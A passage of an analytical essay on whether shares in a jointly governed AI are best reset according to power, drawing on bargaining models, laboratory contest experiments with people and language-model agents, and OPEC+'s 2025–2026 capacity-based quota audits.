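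The moral case for counting arms built for a reset is therefore weak. Braithwaite's scheme counts them only because it takes the threat point as given. Buchanan's argument is mostly about stability, and it matters only if fixed shares would break down.

### When a fixed share survives

Gauthier's claim that nobody gains from ending an agreement is true only up to a certain imbalance of power. Let p be A's chance of winning a fight for the AI. If A leaves, it expects a fraction (1−d)p of the AI's value, where d is the breakdown loss. A therefore stays as long as its share is at least that large:

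$$s_A \ge (1-d)\,p$$

B makes the same comparison with its own share, $1-s_A$, and its own chance of winning, 1−p. Both stay as long as

$$1-\frac{1-s_A}{1-d} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{s_A}{1-d}$$

The table below shows the resulting limits on A's chance of winning for two possible divisions. The last column shows how many times as strong as its rival a party must be to break an equal split when the decisiveness m is 1.

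| Breakdown loss d | 50–50 split survives | 60–40 split in A's favor survives | Lead that breaks a 50–50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 to 56% | 56 to 67% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 33 to 67% | 47 to 80% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 17 to 83% | 33 to 100% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 100% | 20 to 100% | None |

With a breakdown loss of 0.4, the equal split therefore survives quite large shifts in power. If fights are more decisive, a smaller lead can break it. When m is 2, a lead of 2.2 to 1 is enough.

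Whether the 50–50 split holds also depends on how the losses from a fight are divided. The formula assumes that the winner gets a damaged prize and the loser gets nothing. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996), a fight takes a fixed amount from each side, whoever wins. If the loss of 40 is divided equally in this way, the 50–50 split fails once A's chance of winning passes 70 percent.

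In Powell's model, two states bargain over territory, each unsure how willing the other is to fight. The risk of war depends on the gap between a state's share of the territory and its power. The risk is zero when the gap is small and generally rises as the gap widens. This contradicts both the theory that balanced power keeps the peace and the theory that a dominant power does. Earlier statistical studies had supported each theory about equally often, as one would expect if they measured power but not the gap.

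*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for states whose shares depend on slow-changing political institutions. In the simplest version, a state attacks when its chance of winning exceeds its political share by more than the cost of war. Nobody knows this cost in advance, and every value between nothing and the whole prize is equally likely. The chance of war therefore equals the gap between the state's chance of winning and its political share. A state with half the political power and a 70 percent chance of winning has a 20 percent chance of going to war, whereas my-share-or-leave formulas with a fixed d of 0.4 would predict peace.

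When Herrera and colleagues let the two sides bargain over the division, war disappeared from the last period of the model, but it could still occur earlier, when the sides couldn't make binding agreements about later shifts in power. The correlations the researchers found in data on interstate wars are consistent with the theory.

Resets can also drive away a party that expects a large, rapid loss of power, since it may leave before a reset cuts its share. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) describes such a loss as a leading explanation of war.

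Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight today but only a 10 percent chance in ten years, when the first reset is due. The AI is worth 100, d is 0.4 and interest is 5 percent. Leaving now is worth 42 to A. If the reset follows power fully, A's share will fall to 26 percent and staying is worth only 35, so A leaves now. If the shares stay at 50–50, B will leave in ten years, because a fight would then give it 54 percent of the remaining value. If the reset instead gives power a weight w of one third and puts the remaining weight on an equal split, A's share falls only to 42 percent. Staying is then worth 45 to A, and B gets 58 percent, so both stay. Adjusting shares modestly to power can therefore preserve an agreement that would end under either a full reset or fixed shares.

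### An illustration: resets every ten years

This example compares the costs and benefits for two equal parties whose shares fully follow their outside options at each reset. The AI is worth 100, d is 0.4, m is 1 and interest is 5 percent. The parties settle each time and don't arm for the founding. Under the model of repeated resets, arming wastes about 18.

A collapse destroys 40 percent of the remaining value, so on stability alone the resets are worthwhile only if they avert a discounted collapse risk of at least 18/40, or about 45 percent. Because of discounting, a collapse in year 10 counts 61 percent as much as one today, and a collapse in year 20 counts 37 percent as much. The resets would be worthwhile if fixed shares had a 75 percent chance of collapsing in year 10, but not if they were certain to collapse after about year 16.

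This condition is hard to meet. In the simplest version of Herrera and colleagues' model, a state that is certain to win but has only half the political power has a 50 percent chance of going to war in each period. If a period lasts ten years and the first possible war is in year 10, the discounted risk is 44 percent. Even this extreme mismatch does not quite meet the condition, although the comparison is loose because their model measures the cost of war differently.

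Resets can be worthwhile for stability alone only within a narrow range of breakdown losses. The most they can save is the loss from a collapse that would otherwise be certain at the first reset date, which is a fraction d of the value remaining then. From that date on, arming uses up (1−d)/2 of the same value when m is 1, so d has to be above one third. This lower limit falls to 0.2 if m is 0.5. If d is one half or more, an equal split lasts without resets. These limits are slightly too strict, because very unequal parties arm less than equal ones.

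Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Change to the illustration | Waste minus fairness gain | Breakdown risk the resets must avert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 45% |
| Resets also bring a fairness gain of 2 | 16 | 40% |
| Resets also bring a fairness gain of 11 | 8 | 19% |
| Fixed shares would cause half as much arming | 9 | 23% |
| Power weight of one third, rest fixed at one half | 6 | 15% |

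The fairness gains of 2 and 11 percent assume that each person's benefit from the AI grows with the square root of what that person receives. If A's population has grown from 50 to 70 percent of the total but its share is still one half, changing the shares to 70–30 would raise the total benefit by about 2 percent of the AI's value. If A's population had grown to 90 percent, changing the shares to 90–10 would add about 11 percent.

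People who value a just division for its own sake would rate these gains higher. But a formula based on population would bring the same gains without rewarding arms, so the gains are a reason for power-based resets only if the parties can't agree on such a formula. The gains also disappear if power shifts in a different direction from population or need.

A stronger argument for resets is that states also have a reason to arm under fixed shares if they doubt the shares will last. Only the additional arming that resets cause then counts against them. If fixed shares would cause half as much arming as resets, the risk of collapse needed to justify resets falls to 23 percent. If they would cause just as much, any reduction in the risk of collapse makes resets worthwhile.

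### Revising only when a party could leave

The parties could instead keep a 50–50 split and revise it only when one of them would do better by leaving. When d is 0.4, a party reaches that point once its chance of winning a fight passes 83 percent. The incentive to arm then depends on what the stronger party gets when it reaches this threshold.

Suppose both parties already have the same military or AI strength, which they built for other reasons. For a single reset over a prize of 100, with m equal to 1, neither adds to its strength if each already has at least this much:

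| Rule | Existing strength of each party |
|---|---|
| Shares follow power at every reset | 15 |
| 50–50 until the trigger, then full renegotiation | 5 |
| 50–50 until the trigger, then just enough to make the strong party stay | 0.5 |

If each party has 5 units of arms, A needs 25 to get a five-to-one lead. The extra 20 would raise its payoff by only 20, from 50 to 70, so A would gain nothing overall. If A instead receives only enough to keep it from leaving, even certain victory would raise its payoff to just 60, so a build-up would be worthwhile only against a rival with almost no arms. Two great powers are probably already strong enough to make a build-up not worthwhile under a trigger, which would therefore cause much less waste than regular resets.

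Full renegotiation creates a dangerous jump near the trigger. If A already has 20 and B has 5, A can gain 20 by spending another 5. Giving A just enough to stay removes the jump, but A may then leave if it overestimates its chances even slightly. The safest version is probably to give A slightly more than its outside option and raise its share gradually as it gets stronger.

The parties would also have to agree on who would win a fight, and a party close to the trigger has a strong incentive to exaggerate its chances. It could move the trigger, too, by building a separate AI program that reduces the breakdown loss. Buchanan expected violations to start well before either side would gain by leaving. If he was right, the parties need to revise the shares before the imbalance reaches 83 percent, and revising them earlier would bring back some of the incentive to arm.

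## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the contest models predict. The models assume that each party works out its best level of arming and chooses it. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that in 30 experiments with Tullock's contest, at a decisiveness m of 1, average spending was 72 percent above the predicted level. In one typical data set, almost 80 percent of the participants overspent, and in some experiments the average participant lost money.

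If states overspent by as much, a reset over a prize of 100 with a breakdown loss of 0.4 would waste about 52 instead of 30. A collapse would destroy only 40, so stability alone could never justify the reset.

Whether states would overspend this much depends on why people do it. One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta had people compete first for money and then for nothing, and those who spent money to win nothing also spent more when there was a prize. Other explanations are mistakes, impulsiveness, and a wish to do better than the rival even at one's own expense. A finance ministry should make fewer mistakes than a student with 30 seconds to decide. But the wish to stay ahead of a rival seems at least as strong among great powers as among participants in experiments, and groups overspend more than individuals do.

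The models predict what makes spending rise or fall much better than they predict how much people spend. As the models predict, people spend more when the prize is larger and when the outcome depends less on luck, total spending doesn't fall as contestants are added, and unequal contestants spend less in total than equal ones. The models therefore seem more reliable for comparing two treaties than for estimating how much the parties would waste under either.

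### Buying arms before dividing the prize

In most contest experiments, players fight over a prize and cannot settle. *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a reset. In it, 108 students from George Mason University were paired to compete for a prize of 100 in each round. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another. In the first round, each player bought between zero and five units of arms and then saw what the other had bought. If both agreed to settle, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms in that round and every later one, and paid for their arms again each time. If either chose to fight, the winner took what the fight left of the prize in that round and every later one, and neither paid for arms again.

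In one version, every unit of arms that either player had bought destroyed 10 of the prize if they fought. In the other, a fight always destroyed 10, however well armed the players were. Smith and colleagues also varied the price of arms:

| Damage from a fight | Price per unit | Units predicted | Units bought | Chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with arms | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | 38% |
| Grows with arms | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
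| Always 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72% |
| Always 10 | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | 70% |

Under the experiment's payoff table, three units each is also an equilibrium, because a player whose rival has three units earns the same by buying two or three. The players in the first row, who appear to have overspent by half, may therefore have ended up in the more expensive of two equilibria, in which a pair that settles spends 60 of every 100 on arms.

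The second row is harder to justify as calculation. Two units at a price of 30 cost 60 a round, and half of the prize is only 50. But Smith and colleagues had told the players that any negative earnings would be rounded up to zero. About 30 percent of results at the higher price were negative, so the rule probably encouraged people to gamble. In the last two rows, the players bought less than predicted, so it isn't safe to assume that people will overspend by 72 percent when they arm first and can then settle.

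People chose to fight much less often when arms made a fight more destructive, but either player could start a fight alone. If the partners chose independently, about six in ten pairs fought when the rate of choosing to fight was 38 percent, and more than nine in ten did when it was 72 percent.

A struggle over a shared AI could resemble either version, depending on what the parties build. Missiles aimed at data centers would make a collapse more destructive, as in the first version, while separate AI programs would make it less destructive.

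Abbink (2019) reports an experiment in which players could add to their weapons in every round, and the better-armed player could pay to strike and wipe out nearly all of the other's future earnings. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace. Trade that benefited both players made a strike less likely, but it didn't necessarily prevent a costly arms race. This partly supports Garfinkel and Syropoulos's models, in which trade strengthens peace, but it gives less reason to hope that trade would also make the parties disarm. Deterrence was also stronger when players couldn't see each other's stockpiles, so a treaty that relies on inspections might weaken it.

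### Rich and poor players

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested the paradox of power, the idea that poorer contenders gain on richer ones unless fighting is very decisive. In 24 experiments, 279 people divided their resources between production and fighting, with the decisiveness of fighting set low or high. The results supported the paradox. A poor player could put more resources into fighting than a rich one and take a larger part of the spoils.

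In the contests that Sheremeta surveyed, by contrast, weaker players cut their spending when they faced someone stronger. The two results are compatible, because Durham and colleagues' players fought over what they had produced, as in the guns-versus-butter model. When the prize is fixed and one player is better at competing, the weaker one has less reason to try. A lagging AI power could be in either position. It would probably arm heavily if the leader had more to lose from diverting its chips, and give up if the leader could also build threats with fewer resources.

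Three other experiments tested whether inequality leads to fighting. According to Schaller and Skaperdas, who reviewed them, Sieberg and colleagues found no such effect, and Kimbrough and colleagues found a smaller one than theory predicted. Herbst and colleagues found that unequal strength led to more fighting when the players had to bargain over the division themselves, but not when the experiment gave them a division to accept or refuse. They attributed this to the uncertainty of bargaining, since neither side knows what the other will demand. This modestly supports writing a formula into the treaty instead of scheduling open talks. None of the three experiments had players invest in strength before bargaining, which is the mechanism in Schaller and Skaperdas's model.

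### Paying a rival not to fight

Two parties that both lose from a contest could agree that one pays the other to stay out of it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested this with 104 students, who competed for a prize of 60 in 30 rounds with changing partners. Theory predicts that without payments each player spends 15, which leaves the pair with 30 of the 60. Without payments, the students actually spent 29.3 each, so each pair spent almost as much as the prize was worth.

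In a second version, one player could offer the other a payment for giving up the contest, and acceptance was binding. An offer of 15 should have been enough, since that is what a well-played contest is worth. The average offer was 26.2, and 68 percent of pairs avoided the contest. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, although the contests that followed earned each player only 3.5. Players who made low offers when proposing also refused offers more often, so some may have preferred to fight. Others may have resented their rival for getting the right to propose by chance.

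In a third version, the player who accepted the money could enter the contest anyway. Theory predicts that nobody offers anything. But players made positive offers 68.5 percent of the time, 14 percent of pairs avoided the contest, and those who did fight spent less. The results for each pair were:

| | Prize kept, predicted | Prize kept, actual | Contests avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 30 | 1.4 | None |
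| Non-binding payments | 30 | 18.7 | 14% |
| Binding payments | 60 | 42.8 | 68% |

An unenforced promise therefore helps somewhat, perhaps because making an offer signals that a player intends to compete less hard. Binding agreements help much more, but they failed in about a third of cases even in this setting, where both players knew the prize and neither had an advantage in the contest. That failure rate makes the models in which the parties settle at every reset look optimistic.

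The timing also differs. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's players spent money only after the offer had failed, so a successful payment saved all of it. Parties to a reset arm before they negotiate, so a payment made during the negotiation comes too late to save what they have already spent. Kimbrough and Sheremeta noted that their results might change if players armed first. To save the cost of arming, a side-payment would have to come years earlier, and the payer would need some way to check that the other party wasn't arming anyway.

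### Does a longer future lead to more fighting?

Garfinkel and Skaperdas predicted that parties who care more about the future would fight more, to avoid arming repeatedly. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, two players competed for 100 points. If they settled, each received half of the points and spent 30 on arms, in that round and every later one. If either chose to fight, both spent points on arms only once, the fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and a coin toss decided who got everything from then on.

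The players chose only once, at the start, and knew how likely each further round was:

| Chance of another round | Settling pays each | Fighting pays each, on average | Chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future led to more fighting, as predicted, but the players responded mostly to whether there was a future at all. The average gain from fighting rose from 15 to 75 between the second row and the third, yet the number who chose to fight hardly changed. A third of the choices were still for peace when fighting paid nearly twice as much. McBride and Skaperdas think caution about risk may explain this. About a quarter of the choices were for fighting when there was no future to win.

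If each round of the game stands for the time between two resets and interest is 5 percent, a 50 percent chance of another round gives the future the same weight as resets 14 years apart, and a 75 percent chance gives it the same weight as resets about six years apart. Settling becomes the better choice only if resets are more than 22 years apart. These figures probably overstate the danger, because a fight in the game damages only one round's prize, while a war over a shared AI could permanently destroy part of what it produces.

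In that experiment, arms were a fixed fee and neither player's strength changed. Tingley studied what happens when one side is about to become stronger in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Player A proposed a division, and B could accept it or start a costly lottery for the whole prize. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 percent chance in every later round. If the game was likely to continue, B should have started the lottery at once, before A became stronger. If it was likely to end soon, A should have been able to avoid the lottery with a generous first offer.

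In the second run of the experiment, when the 72 participants had some practice, B rejected 63 percent of first offers when the chance of another round was 70 percent, and 51 percent when it was 30 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction but weak (p = .08, one-sided). It was clearer among offers that gave B at least half, where the rejection rates were 61 and 45 percent. In theory, B should have accepted every first offer in the short game, where the chance of another round was 30 percent. But many of those offers were too low, averaging 63 percent of the prize instead of the predicted 73 percent.

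A foreseeable shift in power caused trouble even when the future mattered little, mostly because the side about to gain power conceded too little in advance. The same could happen before a reset of the AI's goals that everyone expects to favor one party.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that a longer future had the opposite effect. In their experiment, repeated interaction considerably reduced spending on fighting. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often after a good deal of it and only after players had sent costly signals that they wanted peace. The results probably differ because of what happens to the loser. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, and in Tingley's, one fight settles the conflict permanently. When the same players keep meeting after a fight, they can punish aggression and reward restraint, so the usual argument for cooperation applies again.

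### Language models that invest before bargaining

States could let AI agents prepare and conduct their negotiations, so how these agents treat a future bargain also matters. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played buyer and seller in a game where one side must spend money before the two agree on a price.

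The seller can adapt a piece of equipment for the buyer at a cost of 8, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Nobody else has any use for it. Once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer can offer 1, and the seller will accept because it would otherwise get nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt the equipment, and the two sides miss out on a combined net gain of 4.

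A contract can help by giving the buyer an option to purchase at 15. The buyer uses it only if the seller has adapted the equipment, so the seller earns 7 by adapting. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will again offer 1, and in theory the contract is worthless. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), with the same numbers in euros:

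| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | Agent pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, buyer may renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |

The human sellers seem to have treated the renegotiable price as a standard of fairness that the buyer would respect. The agents ignored it. In one game, the seller agent explained that the buyer would do better by declining the option and offering about zero. This forecast was right, since none of the buyer agents offered more than 1 when Yao and colleagues asked them separately what they would pay for an adapted unit.

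Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit in three versions of the experiment, and investment did not change, so the instruction did not cause these choices. In 48 games, new numbers made adapting a waste of money even with a non-renegotiable option. No seller adapted in these games, which shows that the agents were not simply repeating a textbook rule that options protect investment.

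In a separate test, the agents were buyers who could invest in what they were about to buy, and a program played the seller. When the program set the price, both models invested nothing. When they set it themselves, they chose the most profitable level of investment. They did so in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models also invested little when the program set the price, but they did badly when they set it themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about two thirds of what it could have earned, mainly because it offered far more than the lowest price the program would have accepted.

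The investment in this study made the equipment more valuable and threatened nobody. No agent could spend money to hurt the other or to improve its own position if the talks failed. The study therefore shows that the agents are sensitive to bargaining power, but it does not show that they wish to build threats.

The result does point to a different problem with resets, which the arming models leave out. A state that pays for a data center designed around the shared AI is in the seller's position, because the other parties can demand new terms once the money is spent. According to theory cited by Yao and colleagues, renegotiable contracts can still protect an investment that raises the investor's own payoff, but may fail when the benefit goes to the other side. Parties that expect a reset might therefore invest too little in the joint system and more in programs they could use alone, even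 if none of them wants to threaten the others. People's sense of fairness seems to reduce this problem, but states that delegate to profit-maximizing agents may lose that protection.

All of the games were one-shot, though, and agents that expect to meet again might behave differently. The agents also had to take the contract they were given, and they may be able to agree on better ones if they can negotiate. Yao and colleagues cite work by Wyse and colleagues (2026) in which agents negotiated enforceable contracts that helped them commit to cooperation.

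### What the designs leave out

The stakes in the human experiments were tiny. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's prize of 60 was worth two dollars, so a player who enjoyed winning could overspend and lose very little money. Sessions lasted between one and two hours, and players didn't have to maintain a power plant for twenty years, explain a loss to voters or deal with a treaty that a predecessor had signed. The results are most useful where they depend on the structure of the game, such as whether a fight eliminates the loser. They are of little use for estimating how large a share of its economy a state would spend.

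The researchers also told the players what counted as success and which moves they could make. In Smith and colleagues' game, players could buy only arms. The language models received a payoff for every outcome, whether or not their instructions mentioned maximizing profit. Such designs can show how players use an opportunity to gain leverage when they are given one, but not whether a government, or an AI system with broader goals, would seek one out.

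None of these experiments varied the reset schedule. McBride and Skaperdas changed the chance that the game would continue, as did Tingley. This alters how much the future is worth to the players but not how often they renegotiate. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, players bought arms once and kept the same division until the game ended.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Pairs could share a prize over 20 rounds and buy arms before each renegotiation, with some pairs resetting their shares every two rounds and others every ten. If the players also arm for the first division and their arms last for only one reset, the interval model predicts the same total spending in both groups. The overspending results suggest that frequent resets would waste more than the model predicts, because if people will pay something just to win, however small the prize, ten resets give them ten chances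 to do so rather than two.

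## Oil quotas tied to measured capacity: OPEC+

Oil exporters have planned something close to a yearly reset of shares according to measured strength, which the experiments left out. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, has coordinated production with Russia and other exporters since 2016 in an alliance called OPEC+. In November 2025, the alliance decided that outside auditors would measure how much oil each member can produce, and that the results would guide each member's share of total production from 2027. A year later, after receiving the first results, the members postponed using them.

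### Quotas and baselines

OPEC+ members limit their oil production to keep the price up. Each has a quota, the most it may produce, which the group calculates from a baseline. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* describes a baseline as the level from which a member makes its cuts or increases. If every member must cut by 20 percent, one with a baseline of 5 million barrels a day may produce 4 million, and one with a baseline of 5.5 million may produce 4.4 million. A higher baseline is worth more to a member than a one-time rise in its quota, because it continues to raise the quota after the size of the cuts changes.

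Capacity is the obvious argument for a higher baseline because it also largely determines how well a member would do outside the group. A country that leaves can pump as much as its wells allow, though it will get a lower price if others do the same. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iraq had expanded their capacity and wanted higher baselines. Several African members had declining fields and faced cuts, and Angola left OPEC in 2024 after a dispute over its target.

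This kind of bargaining changed quotas long before there was an audit. Neil Atkinson, formerly of the International Energy Agency (IEA), recalls in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (2026) that a clash between the UAE and Saudi Arabia forced a 2021 meeting to adjourn. In 2024, the group raised the UAE's quota by 300,000 barrels a day, partly to recognize its spare capacity.

### Reserves on paper

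In the 1980s, OPEC members discussed using reserves, the oil in the ground that a country can profitably extract, as one basis for quotas. Within five years, six of them reported sudden increases. BP's annual statistics give these figures, in billions of barrels:

| Country | Year of the jump | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 93 |
| Venezuela | 1985 | 28 | 55 |
| UAE | 1986 | 33 | 97 |
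| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 |

Together, the six raised their reported reserves by about 60 percent. The petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) that the governments did this only to get larger quotas. They accepted that the older estimates, which came from private oil companies, had probably been too low. But they knew of no discoveries or new technology that could explain such a large increase.

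Others regard most of the increase as an overdue correction. Governments had taken over much of the industry in the 1970s, so it isn't surprising that several state companies revised cautious estimates around the same time. Venezuela also began to count more of its very heavy oil.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2006, Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported that internal Kuwaiti records put the country's reserves at about 48 billion barrels, half the official figure. The Saudi figure held up much better. Before the state company Aramco sold shares in 2019, outside auditors estimated its reserves at about 263 billion barrels, slightly more than Aramco had reported. The audit makes it unlikely that the Saudi figure was pure invention, though it can't show what Saudi officials believed thirty years earlier, in 1988. Quota motives and honest corrections probably both played a part, to degrees that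 varied by country.

OPEC never adopted a quota formula based on reserves, so a government that inflated its reserve figure gained at most a better argument for a higher quota. Inflating the figure also cost almost nothing.

### The audit approved in 2025

The new mechanism measures capacity instead of reserves. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports the definition that ministers approved on November 30, 2025. A member's maximum sustainable capacity is the average daily amount of crude oil it can bring into production within 90 days and then keep up for a year, including planned maintenance. The 90-day limit excludes fields years from completion, and the one-year requirement excludes short bursts of pumping. But the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the assessments would also consider planned drilling and new projects, which leaves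 some room for argument about future capacity.

The auditors had from January to September 2026 to complete the first round, and members could have their capacity reassessed every year after that. In the terms used for the shared AI, the reset interval T was one year. In 2023 the alliance had planned to have outside assessments ready for the 2025 quotas, but it postponed them twice.

Members also had to agree on who would measure capacity. According to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*, the group planned to appoint DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas firm that had worked on the Aramco audit, for 19 of the 22 members. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm. Russia and Venezuela were to get a different auditor, probably from India. Iran chose to have its capacity inferred from its average production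 in August, September and October 2026. The United States was at war with Iran during those months, so the average probably reflects what Iran could produce under attack rather than in peacetime.

Bousso (2025), in *New OPEC+ quotas ignite spending surge*, reported that the 2027 quotas would be an equal percentage of capacity for each member. If the group decides to produce Q in total and member i has a capacity of $c_i$, its quota is

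$$q_i = Q\,\frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

This is Tullock's contest formula with decisiveness m = 1 and oil capacity in place of arms. Suppose three members can each produce 10 and the group wants 24 in total, so each gets a quota of 8. If one of them expands to 12, its quota rises to 9 and the other two fall to 7.5. If all three expand to 12, each quota returns to 8, and total idle capacity doubles from 6 to 12.

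The group might respond to the expansion by producing more, but that would lower the price. Like the durable arms in the interval model, a new oil field also lasts for decades and would count in every later audit. Expansion would therefore affect more than one year's quota, even with a yearly reset.

### Did members drill for quotas?

Prince Abdulaziz said that the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning exploration and production. Bousso predicted a wave of investment and listed the plans that members already had:

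| Member | Capacity in late 2025 (million barrels a day) | Planned expansion | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 4.85 | 5 by 2027 | $150 billion over five years, announced November 24, 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | 12 | Two fields adding 0.55 by the end of 2025 | $52–55 billion in 2025 |
| Kuwait | 2.9 | 4 by 2035 | Not given |
| Iraq | About 5 | About 6 by 2028 | Seeking money from BP, Exxon Mobil and others |

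The spending figures cover the companies' whole investment programs, and the part meant to raise quotas is probably small. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, had announced a five-year plan of the same size, $150 billion, in November 2022, three years before the alliance approved the audit. Aramco awarded the main contracts for its two fields in 2019. The Saudi government is also unlikely to have been building mainly for the audit, because in January 2024 it told Aramco to give up a plan to expand from 12 to 13 million barrels a day, although the alliance was already discussing capacity-based quotas.

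According to Atkinson, Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, expanded far beyond its OPEC quota in the 1990s, when no such rule existed, and planned a capacity of 5.6 million barrels a day. Its managers wanted to sell more oil in the United States and saw the quota as an obstacle. Hugo Chávez's election in 1998 ended the plan. Oil companies evidently expand for commercial reasons, even when they can't expect a larger quota in return.

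The capacity that the UAE built and then left idle is the best evidence that quotas mattered. In February 2026, just before the war disrupted shipping, the UAE produced 3.53 million barrels a day. ADNOC put its capacity at 4.85 million, and Atkinson puts it at about 4.3 million, so between 0.8 and 1.3 million barrels a day stood unused. The UAE kept expanding despite this, and the idle capacity helped it win the larger quota in 2024. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* noted that, in general, countries that have invested in capacity want higher baselines, possibly at the expense of others.

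But idle capacity would also be useful to a country that was thinking of leaving, and the UAE did leave. In June 2026, after the UAE's exit, the IEA expected the country's expansion to raise output above 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. So the UAE still wanted the capacity when it had no quota to claim. This doesn't rule out quotas as an earlier motive, because a country without a quota can use every well and so has more reason to drill. No published figure isolates the extra investment that the capacity rule caused, and OPEC+ hasn't yet used the rule to set any quotas.

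### The member that left before its audit

The UAE announced its exit on April 28, 2026, effective May 1, only five months after the alliance approved a rule that favored the country. In its official statement, published in Gulf Today (2026), the UAE cited its current and future capacity and its national interest. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* attributed the exit to anger at Saudi-led quotas. Atkinson adds that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had political reasons to split, as they disagreed over the wars in Sudan and Yemen, competed to be the region's business center, and differed over the UAE's cooperation with Israel against Iran.

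Even a generous audit would have left the UAE with less than it could sell alone. If the group produced 80 percent of its capacity, a member with a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day would get a quota of 3.9 million. That is more than the roughly 3.4 million the UAE was allowed in March 2026, but a country that expects to sell everything it can pump may still prefer to leave.

The war also meant that the UAE had less to lose by leaving. Argus' *UAE to exit Opec* (2026) estimated that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had cut the country's output to just over 1.9 million barrels a day in March, more than 1.5 million below its target. A quota doesn't restrain a member that can't fill it, and the UAE's neighbors couldn't retaliate by flooding the market with oil. A party to a shared AI might likewise leave when the agreement is temporarily worth little, rather than when its own position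 is strongest.

Eight countries had been making the voluntary production adjustments that matter most for supply. After the UAE left, seven remained: Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman.

### Iraq's disputed figure

The ministers were due to approve the new capacities on November 29, 2026. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that Iraq held up the assessment, which put its capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Kazakhstan also thought its figure was too low. Bloomberg reported that the assessment put Iraq's capacity at 5 million and that Iraq claimed 5.2 million.

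The gap is only 4 to 6 percent, but it is worth disputing. If quotas were 80 percent of capacity, an extra 300,000 barrels a day of audited capacity would raise Iraq's quota by 240,000. At the late-November price of about $91 a barrel, that would bring in about $8 billion a year before costs.

Iraq also wanted more than a correction. The day after the meeting, its deputy prime minister for energy said it was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, well above what Iraq itself said it could sustain. Scott (2026), in *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push*, described another weakness in Iraq's case, a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between the production Iraq reports and what independent analysts measure.

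The war made these figures harder to check. Iraq's exports fell from 99.8 million barrels in February to 9.9 million in April, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026). Auditors had to estimate what the country could produce if tankers could reach it. Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy pointed out that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, so an audit based on recent output could reduce its quota substantially.

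The alliance kept its existing targets for the first quarter of 2027. Members that want more talks with the consultants have until the end of March, and Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) gives June 6, 2027 as the date for a decision, unless market conditions permit an earlier one. Under the original timetable, the audit for 2028 would begin in March 2027, before the first audit had changed any member's quota.

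While the talks last, a member whose capacity has fallen keeps its old quota, and one that has expanded has to wait for a larger one. Leon noted that OPEC+ would enter 2027 producing more than 2 million barrels a day below its quotas. Members were thus arguing about quotas that many of them couldn't currently fill, presumably because they expected the new baselines to matter once the wars ended.

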